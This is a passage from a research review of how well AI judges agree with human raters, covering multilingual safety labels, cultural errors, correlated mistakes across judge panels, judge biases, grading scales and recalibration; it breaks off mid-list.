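*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries. Two open-weight models answered prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, as well as jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people then labeled the same answers.

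The judge's labels differed from people's by more than 5% in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language in which the institutes tested them, while privacy caused the most in English.

A weak command of the language doesn't explain this pattern well. Kiswahili has much less training text than Japanese or French, yet it stayed within 5%. In one of the Japanese tests, 62% of the answers were in English. The most common reason for disagreement was that an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, and this also happened in English. For example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The answer explained what the test requires and recommended legal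 advice. The judge accepted it because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

Local conventions caused some of the other errors. A blunt refusal can seem rude in Farsi, so the models often explained themselves first and declined later. The judge missed these refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. Something similar may have happened in Japanese. This table adds up the results for both models on 400 prompts each:

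| | People: refusal | People: acceptable, not a refusal | People: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: refusal | 217 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge: acceptable, not a refusal | 159 | 313 | 59 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The judge missed 42% of the refusals and 53% of the unacceptable answers, and all its errors put answers in the middle category. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may be why they never overturned a "refusal" or an "unacceptable". In Kiswahili, by contrast, the judge labeled more answers as refusals than people did.

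Comparisons between languages are shaky because each language had its own annotators, often only one. French and English annotators sometimes reached opposite verdicts on answers with nearly the same content. The institutes ran the tests around the start of 2025, so newer AI judges may do better.

Fu and Liu (2025), as summarized in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), provide more direct evidence that language matters. They measured how consistent judges' verdicts were across 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of only about 0.3. Consistency was lowest in languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training clearly helped.

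### Mistakes that local readers notice

An answer can be fluent and factually possible and still seem wrong to anyone who lives in the place it describes. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of such mistakes, cites a story set in Bangladesh whose character sits in a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story treats jasmine as one of the pleasant smells of an Indonesian city, but Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

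In one study, language models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two AI models each marked the passages they thought were culturally or linguistically wrong. A marked passage counted as an error only if the native speakers who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

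Ten AI judges then looked for these errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it flagged were on the list. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, was 0.51 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged fewer passages. It found 36% of the errors, and 55% of the passages it flagged were on the list.

These scores probably favor Gemini and GPT judges, because earlier Gemini and GPT models helped make the list. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

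The judges did worst where they had to interpret the culture rather than check a fact. The table gives the range for the six judges with the highest F1 scores.

| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | 36–72% |
| Wrong fact about the culture | 38–69% |
| Wrong associations, as with jasmine | 25–55% |
| Cultural concept too broad or too narrow | 28–47% |
| Essential cultural context left out | 19–31% |

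Errors of interpretation, including misjudged tone, made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0% for GPT-5.1. A developer who relied on GPT-5.1 to review such texts would therefore fix the spelling and dates but leave in many of the scenes that put local readers off.

Checking an answer against a list of documented customs doesn't solve this. One answer about Korean desserts mentioned black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream. An automated check accepted it as consistent with the documented custom that Korean garlic bread is often sweet. Korean annotators marked it as unnatural because no such desserts exist.

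A native speaker who hadn't seen the list of errors would also miss some of them, and some of the judges' false alarms may be real mistakes on which the two annotators disagreed. An F1 of 0.51 therefore doesn't mean that judges are half as good as people. The scores also can't be used to rank countries, because the Bengali answers contained many obvious language mistakes, which may have distracted annotators from subtler ones.

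### Riddles with more than one right answer

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show no gap between AI judges and human raters. The benchmark contains 6,191 riddles collected from native speakers in 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The solver has to read the date as 9 November and recall that Germans call it the *Schicksalstag* (day of fate). Native speakers graded 68,067 different answers by AI models, and two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded many of the same ones.

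On 4,018 answers that two native speakers graded, the speakers agreed with each other about which were correct with a kappa of 0.80. The AI judges agreed with the speakers about as closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81.

But the judges had the riddle writer's own answer, so they needed little cultural knowledge to grade an answer that matched it. They did much worse when a native speaker had accepted an answer that differed from the writer's, such as another name for the same game. Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of these answers, compared with about 5% of the answers labeled simply correct.

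Valid alternatives made up about 38% of the correct answers that exact text matching had missed. By a rough calculation, a judge would reject about 13% of the correct answers that reach it (0.38 × 27% + 0.62 × 5%). A model that knows several local names for things would be marked down the most.

Missing knowledge is a likely reason for these rejections, but judges may also stick too closely to the reference answer. GPT-4o, for example, rejected correct answers about Korean fire-safety law that went beyond a short official answer. Native speakers also often disagreed about whether an answer was a "different valid answer" or just "correct", so the category is not clearly defined.

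Agreement between AI judges and people ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili in Kenya to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Agreement between native speakers varied about as much, from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda, so low agreement with a judge isn't necessarily caused by the judge's errors. However, the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much of the riddles' difficulty comes from language. When they gave five models English translations of riddles from five of the hardest communities, accuracy rose from 22% to 32%. The same models scored about 69% on riddles from communities with widely used languages, so translation closed only about a fifth of the gap. AI judges graded the English answers without native speakers, so some valid answers may have been marked wrong. The test also measured how well models solve riddles, not how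 well they judge answers, but a model that can't solve a riddle even in English probably lacks the local knowledge to recognize an unexpected answer as valid.

### When two populations disagree

Convenience-store food suggests low quality to many Americans, but in mainland China it has a reputation for being fresh and reliable. An AI judge's rating of a picture of such a meal can't match both views.

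In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VOIR DIRE from 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half Chinese. Each image came with an evaluative question to be answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Five US and five mainland Chinese raters answered all the questions. Ratings were fairly consistent within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the US raters and 0.74 for the Chinese raters, but the correlation between the two groups was −0.12.

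Six judges, three from US developers and three from Chinese ones, then rated the images. The table shows the average distance in points.

| | Judges to US raters | Judges to Chinese raters | US raters to Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American images | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese images | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |

The judges' ratings were much closer to the Chinese raters' on Chinese images, and slightly closer to the US raters' on American images. This may reflect how rarely the judges gave low ratings more than any cultural preference. Depending on the judge, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2, while the US raters' consensus was 2 or lower on about a third of the images. Each group of raters also rated its own culture's images higher on average, so a judge that rated nearly every image highly would be closer to the home group on both sets.

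Switching the prompt between English and Chinese made almost no difference, and the developer's country made a small one. On Chinese images, the judges from US companies were 1.00 points from the Chinese raters and 1.74 from the US raters, while the judges from Chinese companies were 0.88 points from the Chinese raters and 1.92 from the US raters. All six judges were closer to the Chinese raters. The effect of the developer's country was not statistically significant when measured by correlation instead of distance.

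Lee and colleagues deliberately included images the groups would disagree on, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary images. When they repeated the test with 30 pairs of real photographs, they found the same pattern, but weaker. All ten raters were fluent in both cultures, and people who know only one culture might disagree more.

The judges in *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) were too strict, unlike the previous ones, which were too generous. The study had models give advice about social situations in 75 countries, such as what an Indonesian host should do with a wrapped present. (By local custom, the host puts it aside and opens it later.) Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, read the documented custom and decided whether the advice followed it. Three people labeled a sample of 65 answers, some more than once, for a total of 105 labels. The people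 said the advice followed the custom 59.0% of the time, and the judges 48.6% and 49.5%. When a judge and a person disagreed, the judge was stricter about 86% of the time.

The judges' kappas with people were 0.72 and 0.73, and the sample is small, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The gap probably has a different cause from the one on VOIR DIRE. When the prompt includes a written custom, a judge can mark down any departure from the text, while a person may accept advice that fits the custom's intent. Three annotators can't represent 75 countries, so their leniency is not evidence of what Indonesians or Thais would accept.

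### Whose judgment does an agreement figure represent?

An AI judge's overall agreement with human raters depends on who the raters are. Suppose a judge agrees with 90% of the verdicts from one population and 50% of those from another. The same judge's overall agreement is 82% if 80% of the raters come from the first population, but 58% if only 20% do.

Averaging the groups' ratings before comparing them with the judge's can be worse. If US raters give an image a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4, the average is 3, so a judge that gives it a 3 appears perfect but matches neither group. The judges on VOIR DIRE avoided the bottom of the scale, so averaging would have made them appear to agree more with human raters. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

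Many studies have too few raters to show whether the gap grows across cultures. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checked its judges in seven countries with one annotator per country, so it can't separate a country's norms from one person's opinions. By contrast, *CuBEs* (2026) recruited at least five annotators from each of 12 cultures and reported how well they agreed within each culture. Other studies lack human ratings in some or all of the languages they cover. Of the 33 papers in the survey of multilingual judging, one built a judge for five languages but compared it with people only in English, and eight had no human or other reference labels to check the judge against.

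Speakers of the same language may live under different laws and norms, so matching raters to prompts by language isn't enough. In the ten-language exercise, the Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but the annotator applied the laws and norms relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would respect the copyright on T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which had expired in Canada in 2016. An annotator in a country where the copyright was still in force might have labeled the same answer differently.

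Groups within a country also differ. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and people what counts as reasonable in legal questions. The models' answers were closer to those of older, white, male and more educated respondents than to those of other groups. The differences on individual questions were often small but tended to go in the same direction. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a judge with the same leanings would agree most with raters from those groups. The native speakers in *JuICE* came mostly from universities, so even a judge that matched them perfectly might miss what an older or less educated reader would notice.

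### Do personas and local examples close the gap?

Developers often try to adapt a judge by telling it to answer as a member of a particular group. On VOIR DIRE, this helped somewhat. The judges' average distance from raters of the image's culture was 0.81 points when the persona came from that culture and 1.09 when it came from the other culture. But on Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese raters than to the US raters even when told to answer as an American. The best combination of model, persona and language was still 1.26 points from the US raters.

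The judges' avoidance of low ratings could account for much of their cultural lean. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two are separate, because the lean persisted under the personas, but the avoidance persisted too. On the images that US raters scored 2 or lower, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 only 22% to 27% of the time, even with the strongest American persona.

An average can also hide larger gaps for particular groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that describing a demographic group to a judge moved its ratings closer to those of some groups and further from those of others, especially minority groups. These effects offset each other, so the average effect was small.

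Showing the judges examples of local ratings worked no better. Lee and colleagues gave them five images with ratings from one of the groups, one for each point on the scale. The judges then gave more 5s but no more 1s or 2s. Their ratings of Chinese images moved slightly further from the US raters' ratings, even when the examples came from US raters. On the riddles, ten examples changed the judges' kappa by about 0.01 or less.

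In *JuICE*, Gemma 4 31B found 39% of errors when given definitions and examples of cultural errors, up from 34% without them, and it improved most on errors of interpretation. But it also raised more false alarms, and its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Examples of only language mistakes and factual errors made the judge worse at finding four of the five types of error that need interpretation.

Describing the local custom in the prompt is more promising, if the description is right. Arif and colleagues found that three models gave advice in line with a country's customs 58% to 75% of the time when the prompt named only the country, and 93% to 96% when it also stated the custom. When the prompt stated the opposite of the real custom, the figure fell to 16% to 43%, although the models had often answered correctly without any description. The study tested models that gave advice, not judges,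 but judges of internet standards relied on an incorrect record in much the same way. A developer who writes local customs into a judge's instructions should therefore have local people check them first.

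## Do different AI judges disagree with people in the same way?

AI judges from different companies tend to disagree with people on the same items. They differ more in how harshly they score and in how easily answer order, length or formatting affect their scores. Developers often combine several judges into a panel, hoping that each will correct the others' mistakes, but this can work only if the judges make different mistakes.

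### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from their most common label.

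Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 pairs. On 51 pairs (5.1%), all nine were wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have all been wrong on the same pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both judges err on exactly the same pairs.

This correlation determines how many independent judges the panel is worth. Count each judge's error on an item as 1 or 0, with variance s², and let ρ be the average correlation between k judges. The variance of their average error is then

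s² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For n independent judges it would be s² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, a formula that Kohli takes from survey sampling:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This panel's nine judges have n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five such judges would have 1.95, and a hundred would have 2.52. Adding more judges could never raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

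Adding more judges doesn't help much because averaging reduces only the errors that judges don't share. On the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, no voting rule could have produced the right label because no judge voted for it.

The formula also doesn't account for shared harshness, because a constant offset doesn't change correlation. Nine judges that all score every essay 60 points too low could have nine effective votes, and their average would still be 60 points too low.

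### When a panel still helps

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task about choosing the more plausible explanation of events, and on answer pairs from RewardBench.

| | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Plausible explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
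| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel every time, but a developer can't identify the best judge without human labels. On the first set, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average.

*SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. Their errors overlapped about as much as those of the previous panel, with an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. Majority voting probably works better when the judges are about equally good, since weaker judges can't then outvote a much stronger one.

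Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's panel, the figures were about 0.44 and 0.39. The most similar pair in that panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. When he kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking all nine judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

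Kohli also tried replacing the simple majority with more sophisticated voting rules. A simulated panel of independent judges with the same error patterns reached about 94% on the first set, 22 points above the real panel. Across the four tests, the stable voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. The 94% is probably an unrealistic target, because the simulation gives a judge the same chance of success on all pairs with the same label and a similar level of human disagreement. On a pair that people split 51 to 49, even independent human voters would match the majority little more than half the time.

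### How shared mistakes distort scores

Shared mistakes can also make a weak model look better than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 mostly older models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models overlapped more, and the study's regression predicts a rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points.

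The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a model chooses the judge's wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers where the judge is also correct | 55 | 78 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 9 | 5 |
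| Answers the judge marks correct | 64 | 83 |

The weaker model gains four points from the mistakes it shares with the judge. The stronger model loses seven, because the judge rejects 12 of its correct answers on questions the judge got wrong and accepts only five mistakes that they share. The gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 19. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models, where each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated stronger ones.

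Most AI judges read an answer without comparing it with one of their own, so the distortion may be smaller in practice. It probably matters most when a judge has no reference answer and must work out the correct answer itself.

### Confident errors

Rao and Callison-Burch found that newer judges' errors overlap substantially, even when one judge is designed quite differently. Jev, a "decision model", gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human ratings, 84 in all, and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had judged the same items.

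The three judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev, a decision model, in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 50.3%. That baseline already accounts for shared harshness, because it uses how often each judge gives the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the judges gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

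This limits a common way of saving money, in which a cheap judge decides the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. The pair is more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge is right on some items that the expensive one gets wrong. With the three judges as the expensive stage, the best system beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. Taking the median verdict of several judges never gave a statistically significant gain over the most accurate one.

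The two judges of cultural riddles, which shared about two-thirds of their errors, also came from different companies. Nguyen and colleagues had them grade the answers that native speakers hadn't graded, and kept a grade only if both judges agreed. This rule can't catch an error that both make. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that native speakers had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers.

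Disagreement between the two judges still helped identify difficult answers. When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, native speakers disagreed with each other 27% of the time, compared with about 3% when the judges agreed. Having people review the answers the judges disagree on would catch many of the errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that both make.

### Are the human labels wrong?

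Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. If an answer key contains a wrong answer, every model that answers the question correctly will seem to make the same mistake. This could also help explain why better models seem to make more similar errors. Suppose 3 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong. They can account for at most 3 of a weak model's 40 apparent errors, but for 3 of a strong model's 8.

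Vague criteria can have the same effect. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. In HelpSteer2, people's ratings of correctness correlated at 0.94 with their ratings of overall helpfulness. A judge that rated only correctness, as instructed, would therefore often seem wrong.

The sentence pairs have a similar weakness, because Kohli gave the judges the technical terms "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" without defining them. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their verdicts were "contradiction", although people chose that label for only 16.5% of all pairs. The judges may share an interpretation of "contradiction" that the annotators didn't have.

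But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap in Kohli's data. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also drew ten of the hundred human labels at random for each pair, and estimated that ten people had 5.79 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. Because the draws are independent, this correlation comes only from some pairs dividing people more than others. The judges' correlation was nearly five times as high.

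For the rubric judges, it is less clear how much of the overlap comes from the labels, because so many of the confident errors were on items that divided the raters. If the labels are at fault, the judges still disagree with people in the same way, but a developer would need to fix the labels or the criteria rather than the judges.

### Different biases in different judges

Judges with similar overall error rates can have quite different weaknesses. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges for 12 biases with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. Some tests make controlled edits to pairs of answers for which people had chosen a winner, for example by making the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. Others leave the text as it is but switch the order of the answers, or tell the judge that 90% of people prefer the worse one.

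The researchers counted only verdicts that were correct before the change and wrong after it, so that a judge's ordinary mistakes would not count as bias. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that each change reversed for four judges with similar overall results.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 13.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 17.6% | 13.7% | 12.2% |
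| Better answer states its author's race | 12.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 16.9% |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 19.5% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 22.6% |
| Answer order | 9.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 25.4% |
| All 12 biases | 10.2% | 11.8% | 12.3% | 12.4% |

o4-mini was the most vulnerable of the four to length and stated race, and the least vulnerable to claims about what most people prefer. Kimi K2 was far more sensitive than the others to answer order. A fix designed for one of these judges could therefore do little for another.

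Some of the reversals are random. Across all 12 tests, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. Chance can't easily explain the largest differences in the table, such as the one between Claude and o4-mini on length. But people didn't judge the edited pairs, and some of the edits might have swayed them too.

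Zhou and colleagues identify length, answer order and formatting as the most persistent problems across their judges. The severity varies widely, with length edits reversing between 11% and 74% of correct verdicts. A judge's model family doesn't reliably predict how sensitive it is to answer order. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned strongly toward one position, as noted earlier, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split when Norman and colleagues tested it on MT-Bench.

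### Rankings that change with the benchmark

A judge that matches people well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by Cohen's kappa on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where each comparison has a right answer. That is a fall of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth.

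| | MT-Bench kappa | MT-Bench rank | JudgeBench kappa | JudgeBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 1 | 0.841 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 5 | 0.283 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 8 | 0.309 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 | 15 | 0.653 | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 17 | 0.715 | 5 |

These shifts are so large partly because scores on MT-Bench are close together, with only 0.03 in kappa separating fifth place from fifteenth. The differences on JudgeBench are much larger. Llama 3.3 70B really is much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 at recognizing correct answers, even though the two match people's preferences about equally well. The best judges' rankings changed less. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top five on all three.

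### The grading scale

Even switching from scores out of 5 to scores out of 10 may affect how well AI judges match people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six AI judges scored the same 150 items on three scales. Everyone could use fractions, so the shorter scales didn't force coarser scores.

The researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to compare the judges' average scores with the students'. The ICC resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

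| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but not on sentence similarity or MT-Bench. Each task had only 25 items, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The students also agreed with one another slightly less on the 0–10 scale, so the judges may not be the only reason that scale did worse.

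The task made a much bigger difference than the scale. On open-ended tasks, the judges also agreed less with each other than people did. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the six judges' average score was 0.63 for MT-Bench answers and 0.57 for summaries. The 12 students' average reached 0.90 and 0.93, but averaging more raters raises reliability. By a standard adjustment, six students would have reached about 0.82 and 0.87, still well above the judges.

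This is consistent with the evidence of shared errors, because reliability of this kind falls when some judges are harsher than others, even if all of them misjudge the same answers. The six judges also included Mistral 7B, a small, older model that agreed with people less than the others did.

### Which patterns recur?

The most consistent pattern is that different judges err on the same items, including judges from competing companies, and it holds for sentence pairs, rubrics and riddles. Harsh grading on rubrics is also common, but the degree varies widely, and the Decider showed little of it on essays by English learners. Judges may also commonly stick too closely to a reference answer, but the evidence covers only a few of them.

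Sensitivity to answer order and self-preference both depend mostly on the model. Some judges favor their own answers and others disfavor them, and the direction can also change with the task. Leniency towards refusals also varies between judges.

The preference for length is harder to classify because it depends on the judge, the prompt and the test. On JudgeBiasBench, length was one of the most serious biases. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of MT-Bench answers and the verdicts of any of their 21 judges. The two studies measured different things. JudgeBiasBench lengthened the worse answer on purpose, while the MT-Bench answers were unedited.

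A developer who switches to a new judge should therefore measure its harshness and sensitivity to order, because corrections made for the old judge may no longer fit. The new judge will probably get many of the same items wrong, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on the label for a sentence pair, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

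## Can one predict where a judge will depart from people?

Researchers can often predict how far an AI judge will differ from people on average if they have some human labels for answers of the same kind. They are much worse at predicting whether a person would reject the judge's verdict on a particular new answer.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a chatbot's answers and people pass 70%. A developer who knows this can correct the chatbot's overall score without knowing which verdicts were wrong. Correcting individual verdicts is harder, because the developer has to find the wrong ones. More than 10% of the verdicts may be wrong, since wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the overall score.

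A fair test uses data that played no part in building the predictor. At a minimum, the test prompts should be new, because human ratings of one answer to a prompt make it easier to predict disagreement on another answer to the same prompt. Stricter tests use a new domain, such as law for a predictor built on maths, or a new version of the judge.

### Recalibration with 20 to 320 labels

Recalibration adjusts a judge's probabilities to match how often people give each verdict. Maia Polo and colleagues did this by fitting Bridge to between 20 and 320 human labels, then tested it on a held-out fifth of the data. On BigGen Bench, they kept all answers to the same prompt on one side of the split, so the test prompts were new. They split the Chatbot Arena comparisons at random.

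Recalibration improved accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy (which penalizes confident mistakes most) on average across six judges. A plain logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also helped, but Bridge did better on BigGen Bench. Showing the judge examples of human ratings worked poorly.

Most of the gain came from a version without features, which only divides the judge's hidden score by a constant and moves the cutoffs between verdicts. Suppose people pick answer B 75% of the time when the judge gives it a 95% chance of winning. The log odds are 1.10 for people and 2.94 for the judge, so dividing the judge's score by about 2.7 removes the overconfidence.

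This correction can't change the order of the judge's scores. A small average error afterwards is also weak evidence that the judge is good. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges' scores with workers' ratings, a constant prediction that ignored the judge brought the average error close to zero.

### New domains and new models

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another. Thirteen judges, mostly small open models but also Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including maths, code and summaries. The reference labels came from answer keys and other automatic checks, not from human raters.

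A two-parameter correction fitted on 24 labels from another domain did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a one-parameter correction fitted on 16 labels from the new domain. The simpler formula may account for part of the improvement. The difference between the two domains in the share of correct answers was a weak predictor of the size of the error after transfer, with a correlation of only 0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

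A correction can also fail when the domain and the judge stay the same but the model under evaluation changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges tell correct answers from wrong ones using Youden's J, the share of correct answers a judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A judge that does no better than chance scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B.

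The usual correction for a lenient or harsh judge divides by J, so an error of one percentage point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of 2.6 points for Qwen and about 11 for Gemma. In one comparison of two models, Fiedler found that using the same judge error rates for both made the more accurate model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

### From 80% to 51.9%

Tuning a judge on a few examples can make it look far better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software quality on a five-point scale. After developers tuned its instructions on 15 code directories, it gave the exact reference score on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it did so on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories.

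The full set of 54 directories apparently includes the 15 used for tuning, so agreement probably fell further on new code than the overall figure shows. The 80% agreement in tuning is 12 matches out of 15, and the 51.9% on the full set is 28 out of 54. If the judge repeated its 12 matches, it matched on only 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41%.

Overfitting may not explain all of this drop. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so the judge may have disagreed with that model where it would have agreed with an engineer. Also, with only 15 labels, 12 matches would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%, even without any tuning.

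On the full set, four rounds of adding tighter definitions and extra rules to the rubric left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than at the start. The 51.9% came from a fifth change, which made the judge write its reasons before its score. That raised the number of matches from 23 to 28, a gain small enough that chance may explain some of it.

### Can the judge's confidence identify its mistakes?

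One way to find doubtful verdicts is to recheck those with low confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had cheap judges pass uncertain comparisons to stronger ones, which could decline to decide. On Arena comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system exceeded 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of them. *SCOPE* (2026) also lets users choose an acceptable error rate, and the judge decides fewer comparisons when that rate is lower. Such error guarantees hold on average over many verdicts, and they rely on new comparisons resembling the labeled ones.

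Asking a judge how sure it is can fail badly. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but its confidence was 15 when the description made the answer almost certain and its predictions were nearly perfect. Its confidence also averaged above 90 when it predicted how 100 people had labeled pairs of sentences, although those predictions were poor.

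### Difficulty ratings that don't fit the text

Ehara (2026), in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, doesn't use the judge's confidence or probabilities. Two large open models rated how difficult 10,004 English sentences would be for learners, on a six-level scale. The method then looks for ratings that don't fit the text:

1. A small separate model, ModernBERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
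2. Ehara averages the embeddings for each of the two levels that the judge used most. The line from the easier average to the harder one serves as a scale of difficulty.
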